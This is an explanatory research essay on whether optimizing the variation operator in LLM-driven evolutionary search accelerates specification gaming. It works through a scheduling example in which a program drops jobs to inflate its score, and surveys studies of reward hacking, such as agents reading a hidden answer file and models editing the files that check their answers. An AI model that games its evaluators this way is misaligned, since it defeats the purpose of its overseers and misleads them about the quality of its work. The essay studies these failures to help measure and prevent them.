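# Does Optimizing the Variation Operator Speed Up Specification Gaming?

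## What does it mean to optimize a variation operator?

Evolutionary search is a family of methods in which a computer generates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one, keeps the better ones and alters those to make more. The variation operator is the part that alters them. Traditionally it made a simple random change, such as nudging a number or swapping two lines of code. In many recent systems it is a large language model that reads a candidate program and writes an edited version. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works this way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a generator that introduces variation and an evaluator that acts as the "fitness function", the measure used to choose which candidates produce new ones.

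Designers can also let the operator improve while the search runs. The loop tracks which kinds of edits led to higher scores, favors those, and in some systems rewrites the instructions that produce the edits. This often helps. But a score is only the evaluator's output, and evaluators have flaws. Whether a loop that gets better at raising its score also finds those flaws faster depends a good deal on how "flaw" and "faster" are defined.

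### A loop that schedules jobs

Suppose a team wants a program that assigns jobs to two machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. The test workload has six jobs, lasting 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 hours. The evaluator runs each candidate program on this workload and returns a score of 100 divided by the finish time in hours.

The first candidate deals the jobs out alternately. One machine works for 12 hours and the other for 18, so the score is 100/18, or about 5.6. The loop then selects parents. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), it draws them from the top fifth of the population, with probability proportional to their scores. A language model receives the parents' code and writes offspring, the evaluator scores them, and only the best candidates stay in the population. After a few rounds, one program assigns the longest jobs first and gives each job to the machine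 with less work. The finish time falls to 16 hours and the score rises to 6.25. Since the jobs add up to 30 hours, a schedule that runs every job in full needs at least 15 hours, which scores about 6.67.

The evaluator's mistake is that it checks for duplicated and invented jobs but not for missing ones. Sooner or later an edit will produce a program that schedules the 2-hour job and drops the other five. Its schedule finishes in 2 hours and scores 50. Alongside four programs that schedule every job and score 6.25 each, this program will be the parent of about two thirds of the next offspring.

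The example is a simplified version of a flaw that *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports in a real scheduling benchmark. This type of flaw is much older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how GenProg, an evolutionary system for repairing software, "fixed" a faulty sorting program by making it always return an empty list. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and an empty list counts as sorted.

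### Gaming, overfitting and honest surprises

Specification gaming means raising the score in a way that defeats the evaluator's purpose. In the example, that purpose (the true objective) is to get all six jobs done early, and the job-dropping program raises the score by leaving jobs undone. The program is an exploit, and the missing check is the loophole. Many writers call this reward hacking, though some papers, such as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), keep that term for what happens in training and use "specification gaming" for models in deployment. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy score unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The job scheduler's score does not meet this definition, because dropping jobs raises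 the score and lowers the true reward.

The definition doesn't require intent. A random mutation can produce an exploit as well as a clever model can, so we have to judge a candidate by what it does. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, judges AI agents the same way. Its auditors count an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands show the purpose, whatever reasoning the agent wrote down. They list eleven cases separately because these were too borderline to count.

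Overfitting is a different failure, in which a program fits accidental features of a finite test set. Suppose a program's rule is "5-hour jobs always go to the machine with the longest job". On the test workload, this gives the perfect split, with 10 + 5 on one machine and 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 on the other. On a new workload of one 10-hour job and four 5-hour jobs, it puts all 30 hours on one machine. The program schedules every job and exploits no missing check, but it has learned a rule that doesn't hold for jobs in general. *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real program of this sort, evolved to place AI models on graphics processors. It gives priority to large models, which suits the benchmark workloads but can do worse than the original human-written rule on others.

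A third program might reach the same perfect split by actually comparing combinations. Its choice looks wrong because it gives the 5-hour job to a machine that already has 10 hours of work while the other has only 6, but the resulting schedule is the best possible. The standard example of such a choice is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of the AlphaGo team, who recalls that Go players thought the person operating AlphaGo had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) places Move 37 at one end of a spectrum and, at the other, a robot that flipped a Lego block over because its reward measured the height of the block's bottom face. It says there is no objective way to draw the line between the two.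 In practice, evidence from outside the evaluator helps. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule for Google's data centers in a simulator, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the rule has since recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources in real use.

The three programs respond differently to two simple tests:

| Program | Test workload | New workloads, same evaluator | Test workload, every job required |
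|---|---|---|---|
| Compares combinations | 6.67 | Stays good | 6.67 |
| Sends 5-hour jobs to the longest job | 6.67 | Can fall sharply (3.3 in the case above) | 6.67 |
| Schedules only the shortest job | 50 | Stays very high | Rejected |

The middle column is a held-out evaluation, a test whose results are not used to select candidates or operators. It detects the overfitted program but not the exploit, because the new workloads lack the same check. So a stable held-out score does not rule out gaming.

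A fall in the held-out score does not prove gaming either. It can also come from overfitting or luck, since a loop that keeps the highest of many noisy scores tends to keep lucky candidates, and luck does not carry over to new data. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) ran AI agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and compared public with hidden scores. Even where its AI judges saw no reward hacking, about 70% of the results were worse on the hidden data. On the task scored by accuracy, the median drop was half a percentage point in these cases and 25 points in the others, but the judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference is weaker evidence than it looks. On programming tasks, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that some honest solutions failed a hidden test because of an edge case, while three shortcut solutions from one coding agent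 passed every visible and hidden test.

Some cases are on the borderline between overfitting and reward hacking, whatever the tests show. A program that recognizes the test workload and prints a stored answer would behave like the overfitted program in the table, yet Gabor and colleagues count such hardcoding as reward hacking. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025, quoted in Brooker, 2025) classifies hardcoded behavior as overfitting and reserves "reward hacking" for evaluator loopholes. Two studies that classify these cases differently can therefore report quite different exploit rates for the same behavior.

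### What can change in an operator

A search with an adaptive operator has two loops. The inner loop improves candidates, and the outer loop improves the operator that produces them. The outer loop can act at several levels:

- A numeric step size: the loop adjusts how large the random changes are, for example how many jobs a mutation moves at once.
- The choice among ready-made operators: the loop shifts its effort toward whichever has worked. EvoX, a system by Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, has three to pick from: small refinements, structural redesigns and unconstrained edits.
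- Prompts and search rules: a language model rewrites the instructions for making edits, or the rules for which old candidates to build on. EvoX does this too when progress stalls.
- The code that edits code: the program that writes new candidates is itself open to rewriting, including its tools and its way of working.
- The weights of the generating model: training changes the model that proposes candidates. Liu and colleagues cite SOAR, which alternates search with fine-tuning, and ThetaEvolve, which uses reinforcement learning.

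The levels differ in how much they can store about a loophole. A step size can make drastic edits more common, but it cannot encode the idea "leave some jobs out", which a prompt can state in one sentence.

All the levels rely on operator credit, the signal the loop uses to favor one operator over another. This is usually the score gain of the candidates an operator produced. In the scheduling example, the edit that introduced the longest-first rule raised the score by about 0.7 points, and the edit that dropped five jobs raised it by nearly 44. An outer loop that uses only score gains will give the second kind of edit over sixty times as much credit as the first. This is the basic reason to suspect that optimizing the operator might speed up gaming, although a single large gain does not guarantee that the operator can learn anything reusable from it.

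Real systems do not always separate the operator from the rest of the search. Zhou and colleagues explain that OpenEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, uses a fixed, hand-tuned strategy. AdaEvolve replaces it with one that adjusts during the run. According to *EvoRank* (2026), which builds on AdaEvolve, the earlier system splits its population into semi-isolated groups, gives more iterations to groups that have improved recently, and adapts how much each one explores. Zhou and colleagues add that it provides higher-level advice when progress stalls. Comparing AdaEvolve with OpenEvolve therefore tests several changes at once, only some of which concern the operator.

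### What "accelerate" could mean

Speeding up specification gaming could mean that the first exploit appears earlier. To measure this, researchers would run the same task many times each with an adaptive operator and a frozen one, audit the candidates, and record how much budget each run had used when its first exploit appeared. Runs without an exploit have to stay in the count, so the result is best reported as a curve showing the fraction of runs that have produced an exploit by each budget level. A handful of runs is too few because exploits may be rare. If 5% of runs produce one, it takes forty runs to have an 87% chance of seeing at least one.

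If the adaptive loop finds its first exploit earlier, that might only mean it does everything faster, including legitimate improvement. Studies therefore need a different measure, the share of score gains that comes from exploits. They can compute it from the gaming gap, which is the part of a gain that disappears under audit or held-out evaluation. In the example, the score rose from 5.6 to 50, a gain of about 44.4. An auditor who credits only complete schedules would accept only the rise to 6.25, a gain of 0.7, so the gap is 98% of the total gain. A held-out evaluation on new workloads would instead measure overfitting and luck, so studies should report the two gaps separately. The fraction of runs whose final winner is an exploit is also worth reporting, because a single exploit can distort an average.

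Exploits can also become more systematic, which is the most worrying version and the hardest to measure. It covers several things:

- Repetition: how many independent runs find an exploit, leaving aside copies within one run.
- Variety: how many distinct loopholes they find.
- Transfer: whether the optimized operator, frozen and moved to new tasks with different evaluators, produces more exploits there than the original operator does.
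- Recovery: how soon an exploit reappears after the designers patch the loophole, with both operators restarted from the same population.

The frozen-operator control is particularly necessary when measuring recovery. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists patched their energy model, and the next run broke another physical law. Nothing in the account suggests that the operator had learned from its first success, and an evaluator with more than one loophole is enough to explain the second exploit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that reports of reward hacking state the number of independent runs, the rule for judging exploits, and whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed.

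All of these comparisons need matched budgets, because more attempts mean more chances to find a loophole. If each candidate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an exploit, 1,000 candidates will include at least one exploit 63% of the time, and 1,900 candidates will 85% of the time, even with the same operator. Matching the number of candidates is not enough, because methods differ in how much computation they use per candidate. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured this computation in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A candidate took 23,000 tokens on average under OpenEvolve and 34,000 under AdaEvolve, and on one task the most computationally intensive method used 1.9 times as much computation per candidate as the least intensive. Part of this computation comes from extra model calls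 that some methods make to guide their search, which a count of candidates leaves out.

Matching by number of candidates shows whether each candidate is more likely to be an exploit. Matching by tokens shows whether the same number of tokens produces more exploits, provided that the count includes all the tokens the outer loop uses to improve the operator.

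## Under what conditions should an optimized operator find loopholes sooner?

Operator credit cannot favor exploits until the search has produced one. Before that, an adaptive operator learns only from legitimate successes, which may make it less likely to try the edits that lead to exploits. A small hypothetical model helps show when this matters. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from any particular system.

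### A model with two kinds of edits

Suppose a share q of an operator's proposals are exploit attempts, meaning edits that would game the evaluator if they worked, and the rest are honest edits. An honest edit succeeds 10% of the time and raises the score by 1 point. An exploit attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time but raises the score by 30 points. The mean credit per proposal is c_h = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for honest edits and c_e = 0.005 × 30 = 0.15 for exploit attempts.

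The outer loop shifts its proposals toward the kind with the higher mean credit:

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(c_e − c_h)

Here t counts updates to the operator. This form is known as the replicator equation, which biologists use to model types that compete within a population. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a closely related equation for language models trained on pass/fail scores. In both versions, a type that starts with zero share can never appear. That limit applies to an operator that only shifts effort among existing kinds of edits, but it might not apply to one that writes new prompts or code.

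If the loop used the true averages, the share of exploit attempts would grow from the start, rising from 1% to 50% in about 92 updates. But the loop has to estimate the averages from the candidates evaluated so far, and exploit attempts look worthless until one works.

With a fixed operator and q at 1%, each proposal has a 0.01 × 0.005 chance of being a successful exploit, so the first one takes 20,000 proposals on average. Nearly 2,000 honest edits succeed in that time. An adaptive operator learns from those honest successes while its estimate of c_e is still zero, and under the equation, q then falls from 1% to 0.1% in about 23 updates. If the loop then holds q at 0.1%, the expected wait for a successful exploit is 200,000 proposals. If q instead keeps falling, with 1,000 proposals between updates, the operator would make only about 100 exploit attempts in total, and about 60% of runs would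 never produce a successful exploit.

The first successful exploit earns as much credit as thirty honest successes, so a loop that weights recent gains heavily might raise q to 50%. The adaptive operator then finds an exploit every 400 proposals, while the fixed operator still needs 20,000 for each one. They reach their tenth exploit at almost the same point, the fixed operator after 200,000 proposals and the adaptive one after 203,600. After 400,000 proposals, the fixed operator has produced about 20 exploits and the adaptive one about 500.

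So the model predicts that an adapted operator will repeat exploits faster, but not always that it will discover them sooner. The same runs could therefore suggest that adaptation makes a search safer if researchers measured only the time to the first exploit, or less safe if they counted exploits.

### Discovery and repetition in experiments

Reinforcement learning offers a partial check on the model because it turns a language model into an adaptive operator, adjusting its weights so that higher-scoring answers become more likely.

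Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a model to write programs and scored it with tests that had three known loopholes. Exploits made up at least 25% of its answers after about 164 training steps. They then trained a copy against the complete tests for 80 steps, and its rate of exploits fell from 40% to 3%. When they brought the flawed tests back, the rate passed 25% again within 22 steps. Some of this speed-up comes from starting at 3%. The experiment also measured how long exploits took to become common, so it doesn't show when the first one appeared.

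Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a similar pattern without any training. They had AI agents play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games and the answer hidden in a file they could find. The agents often played several games before first reading the file, but after that they almost always read it again. The repetition could also arise if some runs were more prone to cheating from the outset, but that wouldn't easily explain why the first cheat came so late. Two of the five models in the wider study never cheated in this setup.

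Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measures how rarity affects the delay. The company trained a small model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word in each experiment. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and reached 50% after 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps, and "copper" started at 0.3% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was still just below 50% at step 100.

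The replicator equation fits the more common words well but underestimates how long the rare ones took to reach 50%. With a constant credit gap, that time depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. Fitted to "forgotten" and "midnight", the equation predicts about 25 steps for "copper" and 28 for "Tuesday", far fewer than they took. At first, "Tuesday" would have appeared in a batch of 128 stories only about once every five steps, so training had little to reinforce. We have only one figure per word, so the exact sizes of these errors mean little. Still, a frozen model would have kept using "Tuesday" in 0.16% of its stories, while the adaptive one ended up using it in nearly half.

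Rare exploits don't always become more common, though. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with an evaluator that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase. When the phrase started out rare and usually appeared with wrong answers, it became rarer during training. This resembles the falling q in the two-type model, although here the exploit worked every time it was used. The result probably differs from "Tuesday" because the arithmetic models could also earn full reward by learning to add correctly, while the story prompt made no other demands.

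### What can remove the delay

Partial credit for near misses can reverse the prediction. The scheduling evaluator unintentionally gives such credit. A longest-first program that leaves out only the 2-hour job finishes in 14 hours and scores 7.1, up from 6.25. If it leaves out only the 10-hour job, it finishes in 11 hours and scores 9.1. These programs are small exploits, and their higher scores can lead the outer loop to try dropping more jobs.

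In the two-type model, suppose that one exploit attempt in ten is a near miss worth 2 points. Near misses alone give exploit attempts a mean credit of 0.2, twice that of honest edits, and the first near miss arrives after about 1,000 proposals. If the loop responds by raising q to 10%, the first full exploit follows after another 2,000 proposals on average. The adaptive operator therefore finds a full exploit in about 3,000 proposals, compared with 20,000 for the fixed one. Beigi and colleagues scored programs by the fraction of tests passed, so their model could also earn partial credit. Programs that passed the flawed tests and only some of the complete ones became more common before outright exploits took over. However, they did not run a version without partial credit, so we can't tell how much partial credit sped up the exploits.

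Experience from earlier tasks can also help, because it raises the starting share. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a model trained to exploit scoring flaws in one area and tested in others. Training on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raised its rate of gaming on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. An increase of that size in q would cut the fixed operator's first wait from 20,000 proposals to about 3,000. This transfer isn't universal. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was unexpectedly hard to get models to hack through reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one coding problem to the next. Its fine-tuning experiments suggest that the GPT-OSS models carry the habit over much more readily.

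A generator may also know common loopholes before the search begins. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model could edit the file that checked its answer. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat. They then gave the resistant models about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which showed cheating. These models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but most learned to during training, and two reached rates of 80–90%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout.

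To isolate the effect of starting knowledge, Khalifa and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they kept the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheating examples. The 5% version was the slowest to begin cheating in all three small models they tested. This fits the two-type model, where a larger starting share leads to earlier discovery.

The starting rate is only one factor. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) analyzed 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems and recorded when exploits first made up half of the answers. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, and it varied between runs with the same settings. More answers per problem led to earlier exploits, as we would expect if the bottleneck is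 finding the first few. But *SimHack* measured time in training steps, and a step with 64 answers per problem uses four times as many candidates as a step with 16, so reaching that point in fewer steps might not mean reaching it with fewer candidates.

### How the credit rule treats large gains

Once an exploit has appeared, its influence depends on how the loop turns a gain into credit. The numbers of the two-type model give very different answers under four simple rules:

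| Credit for a successful edit | Mean credit, honest edits | Mean credit, exploit attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point, whatever the gain | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Square root of the gain | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| The gain itself | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Square of the gain | 0.1 | 4.5 |

The first two rules favor honest edits even when the loop has seen plenty of exploits. Crediting the gain itself favors exploits by a factor of 1.5, and squaring it does so by a factor of 45. Squaring is a convex rule, meaning each extra point of gain earns more credit than the point before. Under a convex rule, an operator that gains 10 points once in a hundred tries earns more credit than one that gains 1 point once in ten tries, although their average gains are equal. Crediting each operator for the best candidate in a batch has a similar effect. The best gain averages about 19 points in a batch of 200 exploit attempts and 1 point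 in a batch of 200 honest edits.

Convex credit rules make sense for many searches because the goal is a rare breakthrough. These rules favor any large jump, whether or not it is an exploit, so they speed up gaming mainly where large jumps are more likely to be exploits. They also don't help find the first exploit unless near misses earn credit. EvoX and ShinkaEvolve, which both use language models to edit programs, have their own credit formulas.

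### Stronger selection overstates the winner

An optimized operator also affects how far the evaluator can be trusted. It proposes more high-scoring candidates, so the loop selects winners with more extreme scores. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which this can weaken the link between a score and the goal behind it, two of which matter most here.

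Regressional Goodhart arises when a score equals true quality plus noise, because picking the highest score also picks favorable noise. Suppose quality and noise are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 candidates scores 2.2 on average, and the best of 1,000 scores 4.6. Half of the score is noise in both cases, so the overstatement grows from 1.1 to 2.3 points. True quality rises by the same amount, so the stronger search still finds better candidates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to handle, because someone who knows the size of the noise can discount the score. The outer loop has the same problem when it picks operators, because the one with the highest measured credit probably benefited from noise.

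Extremal Goodhart is closer to specification gaming. It occurs when selection pushes candidates into a region where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. In the scheduling example, any candidate that scores above 6.67, the limit for complete schedules, must have benefited from a flaw in the evaluator. *Embedded Agency* notes that such a sharp change is harder to anticipate than ordinary noise. Designers cannot predict it from the low scores they see early in a run.

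The harm from strong selection depends on how often the score contains very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes a score that equals the goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates fades to zero, but extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, which makes huge errors fairly common, that correlation turns negative, so pushing the score higher makes the true result worse. A loophole worth 30 points among honest gains of 1 point looks more like the power-law case, although the error from a real exploit may not be independent of the goal.

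These results concern how misleading a winner is, and they do not settle how soon an exploit appears. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimization moves models into an evaluator's blind spots because high scores are easier to reach there. That hypothesis would fail wherever honest improvement is easier.

### Drift through small accepted steps

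Gaming can also build up without a rare first discovery. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a series of updates can raise the measured score and lower the true score at every step. The measured score counts the tasks a program solves within a fixed time limit, while the true score counts every task it would eventually solve.

The proof constructs a chain of programs for 2k tasks. Each new program solves one more task quickly, but gives up on another task that the previous program solved slowly. With six tasks, the chain looks like this:

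| Accepted updates | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In general, after k updates the program solves k tasks in time, up from none, but it can no longer solve half of the original 2k tasks at all. This happens even though the evaluator measures its own score correctly. Moser and colleagues show that with a time limit and a finite list of proposals, a search can guarantee that every accepted update improves the timed score. The chain shows that this guarantee does not protect the true score over several rounds.

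The result holds without an adversary or a program that has information about the evaluator. But Moser and colleagues chose the programs by hand, so their proof shows that such a chain can exist, not that a search would find it. The time limit also stays fixed, and a longer limit would reveal the loss. They leave open how quickly drift can grow when whatever proposes the updates adapts to the schedule of longer checks.

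Every step in the chain earns one point, so from the first update an adaptive operator would be rewarded for replacing slow solutions with fast ones. The delay in the two-type model would therefore not arise. If honest updates earned less than a point on average, the operator would learn to make more of these replacements. This is an inference from the two models together, since the proof contains no operator that learns.

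### Better operators also improve honest search

The calculations so far kept the success rate of honest edits at 10%, which biases the comparison against adaptive operators. People optimize operators to make honest edits succeed more often. If learning raises their success rate to 20%, their mean credit becomes 0.2. Exploit attempts, with a mean credit of 0.15, then become less frequent even if the loop estimates their credit exactly. The search can also end sooner. If it reaches the designers' target after 5,000 proposals instead of 20,000, the chance that a run with q at 1% produces an exploit along the way falls from 63% to 22%.

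But the same learning may make exploit attempts more successful. If the success rates of exploit and honest attempts both double, the gap in credit also doubles, and the operator moves toward exploits twice as fast. The outcome depends on how much credit the operator can get from exploits compared with honest work.

Rad and colleagues make the optimistic side of this argument precise with a mathematical model. It uses the rate at which an evaluator passes correct answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. If the difference is positive, wrong answers die out, and the evaluator's errors only slow down learning. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. When they trained a model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted scores, the switch occurred where they expected.

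That result depends on pass/fail scoring, which prevents an exploit from earning more than an honest success, so the exploit attempts in the two-type model would earn 0.005 and disappear. The result also assumes that the evaluator is equally likely to err on every wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a model can learn to trigger a systematic error, but not a random one, if it produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A model that learned to trigger an error every time would no longer be limited by the 0.5% success rate.

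Egashira and colleagues showed this with an evaluator that accepted answers close to the correct number. By about step 50, the evaluator was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy stopped improving. The exploit was so similar to answering honestly that the model hardly had to search for it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise links large differences in when exploits take hold to how closely a scorer's bias is entangled with the task.

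*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) provides good evidence that optimization does not always amplify an evaluator's loopholes. It used programming problems whose tests had natural gaps, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. It found no sign that models learned to exploit the gaps, and in one model family the amount of wrongly rewarded code declined during training. The gaps may have been too scattered or too hard to trigger for exploits to earn more reward than correct code.

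Honest work adds less reward when a task is too hard or nearly finished. Prime Intellect varied the difficulty of a writing task while secretly rewarding the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps when the official requirements were almost impossible to meet, and after 47 to 51 steps when the model met them from the start. When the model could still improve gradually, this took 58 to 77 steps. Roth and colleagues found that most agents cheated more as puzzles became harder. Deng and colleagues found that exploits appeared earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones. They suggest that correct answers became too rare late in training to compete with exploits.

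The scheduling example has the same problem near the end of a run. Once a program scores 6.25, honest edits can add at most 0.42 points, while the gain from dropping five jobs has barely shrunk. At 6.67, honest edits can't earn any credit, so even an exploit that rarely works has a higher mean credit. An adaptive operator could favor honest edits for most of a run and switch to exploits only when no real improvements are left.

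## What does the theory of self-adaptation predict?

The two-type model describes an operator that chooses between kinds of edits. Many older adaptive operators learn only how large a random change should be, and researchers understand them in much more detail. Most of the theory concerns evolution strategies, which are evolutionary methods for problems whose candidates are lists of real numbers, such as the dimensions of a machine part. A mutation adds a random number to every entry, and the step size σ is the standard deviation of these numbers.

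None of this theory is about loopholes. It describes how fast a search can raise its score, so its consequences for gaming are inferences.

### Three ways to adapt a step size

Log-normal self-adaptation gives every candidate its own step size. One generation works like this:

1. Each offspring copies a parent's numbers and its step size.
2. The program multiplies the copied step size by exp(τ N(0,1)), where N(0,1) is a random draw from the standard normal distribution.
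3. The program mutates the offspring's numbers using the new step size.
4. The evaluator scores the offspring. The best ones become parents and keep the step sizes that produced them.

The constant τ controls how quickly step sizes can change. One standard choice is 1/√(2n), where n is the number of variables. With 100 variables, τ is about 0.07, so a typical offspring has a step size about 7% larger or smaller than its parent's.

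The evaluator scores a candidate's numbers but not its step size, so two candidates with the same numbers get the same score even if their step sizes differ. Toussaint and Igel's *Neutrality* describes step sizes as hitchhiking with the numbers they help to produce. A good step size tends to produce good offspring, which carry it into the next generation.

Rechenberg's one-fifth success rule uses a single step size for the whole search and adjusts it to keep the share of mutations that improve on their parent near one in five. The rule increases the step size if more than a fifth succeed and decreases it otherwise. *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (Kumar, Miikkulainen and Liu, 2022) tested a version that doubles or halves the step size after every generation.

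Covariance matrix adaptation, or CMA-ES, also learns which directions to search in. It draws candidates from a normal distribution around a central point. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains how the method updates this distribution in each generation:

- The center moves to a weighted average of the best candidates.
- The covariance matrix, which sets the shape of the distribution, stretches in the directions of recent successful steps. Similar steps then become more likely.
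- The step size grows if the center's recent moves point in similar directions, because fewer and longer steps could cover the same distance. It shrinks if the moves cancel out.

With 100 variables and the usual settings, the update based on the center's recent moves typically raises the variance in their direction by about 2%, so a direction has to succeed many times before the shape changes much. The matrix can store more than a step size, such as the fact that two variables should change together, but far less than a prompt.

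### How much faster an adapted search can be

The standard test problem is the sphere function, where the score depends only on a candidate's distance R from the optimum. Suppose there are many variables, and one parent produces 10 offspring, the best of which replaces it.

Each mutation moves the candidate by σz in the direction of the optimum, where z is a standard normal draw that can be negative. The rest of the mutation goes sideways, which takes the candidate farther away. The squared length of the whole mutation is close to nσ², so the new distance R′ satisfies

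R′² ≈ R² − 2Rσz + nσ²

For small changes, this means that the candidate gets closer by

R − R′ ≈ σz − nσ²/(2R)

Selection favors the offspring with the largest z. Among 10 draws, the largest averages c ≈ 1.54. To get a formula that does not depend on the current distance, we can define a normalized step size s = nσ/R and multiply the progress by n/R as well:

normalized progress = c s − s²/2

*Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (μ/μ_I, λ)-ES for Large Population Sizes* (Omeradzic and Beyer, 2024) uses a more general formula, which reduces to this one for a single parent and many variables. In the simpler formula, the first term is the gain from moving toward the optimum and the second is the loss from moving sideways. Progress is greatest at s = c, where it equals c²/2, or about 1.18. With 100 variables, the best step size removes about 1.18% of the remaining distance in each generation,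 so each tenfold reduction in distance takes about 195 generations. This steady proportional improvement is called geometric convergence.

A fixed step size can't sustain this progress. As R shrinks, s = nσ/R grows, and progress falls to zero when s reaches 2c. If the step size is ideal at the start, s begins at c and doubles when the distance halves, so the search stalls halfway to the optimum. A smaller fixed step gets closer but takes much longer to cover the initial distance. To reduce the distance a thousandfold, an ideally adapted step size needs about 580 generations, while even the best fixed one needs about 21,400.

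With a constant step size, a search that never replaces its parent with a worse candidate does not stall completely. But Auger and Hansen (2013) note in *Linear Convergence of Comparison-Based Step-Size Adaptive Randomized Search* that it converges only sublinearly, so each further tenfold reduction in error takes longer than the one before.

Adaptation rules only approximate the ideal step size, but the one-fifth rule comes close in this example. A mutation improves on its parent when z is greater than s/2, which happens 22% of the time at the best step size. The rule aims for 20%, which gives s ≈ 1.68 and loses only about 1% of the progress. Log-normal self-adaptation depends more on its settings. Omeradzic and Beyer simulated it with 100 variables, 100 parents and 200 offspring. Normalized progress was about 3.5 with a learning rate of τ = 1/√(2n), but only about 1.1 when they halved τ.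 So an outer loop that learns too slowly can lose most of the benefit.

The sphere is also an unusually easy problem because all its directions are alike. Hansen reports that learning the covariance matrix can reduce the number of evaluations by orders of magnitude on problems where some variables need much smaller changes than others.

### Proofs of exponential speed-ups

In *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations*, Dang and Lehre (2016) studied candidates made of n bits. They started with LeadingOnes, a function that counts the 1s before the first 0, so 11101 scores 3. They then changed the score of the all-zeros string from 0 to m, a fixed fraction of n. This makes that string a local peak, because every nearby string scores less. The whole population starts on the peak, and the goal is the all-ones string.

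Each candidate carries one of two mutation rates. The lower rate flips just under 0.41 bits per copy on average, and the higher rate flips at least 1.10. An offspring switches to the other rate with 5% probability. The search chooses each parent by comparing two random candidates and taking the better one, so it sometimes accepts candidates that are worse than the current best.

The two mutation rates help at different times. The higher rate moves candidates off the peak, and some of them start to collect leading 1s. Once a candidate has many leading 1s, the higher rate keeps flipping some of them back to 0, so candidates with the lower rate take over the population. Dang and Lehre prove that this search needs on the order of nλ log λ + n² evaluations on average, where λ is the population size and must be at least proportional to the logarithm of n.

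If the rate is fixed at or below the lower of the two rates, the search almost certainly stays stuck for a number of generations that grows exponentially with n. If it is fixed clearly above 0.69, the search also takes exponential time, because mutation destroys too many leading 1s. Choosing at random between a suitable rate and one that is too high can fail in the same way.

These results assume that the designers supply at least one suitable rate for each stage and that the probability of switching is low enough. The theorems don't cover fixed rates between about 0.41 and 0.69, so they do not show that self-adaptation beats every fixed rate on this problem.

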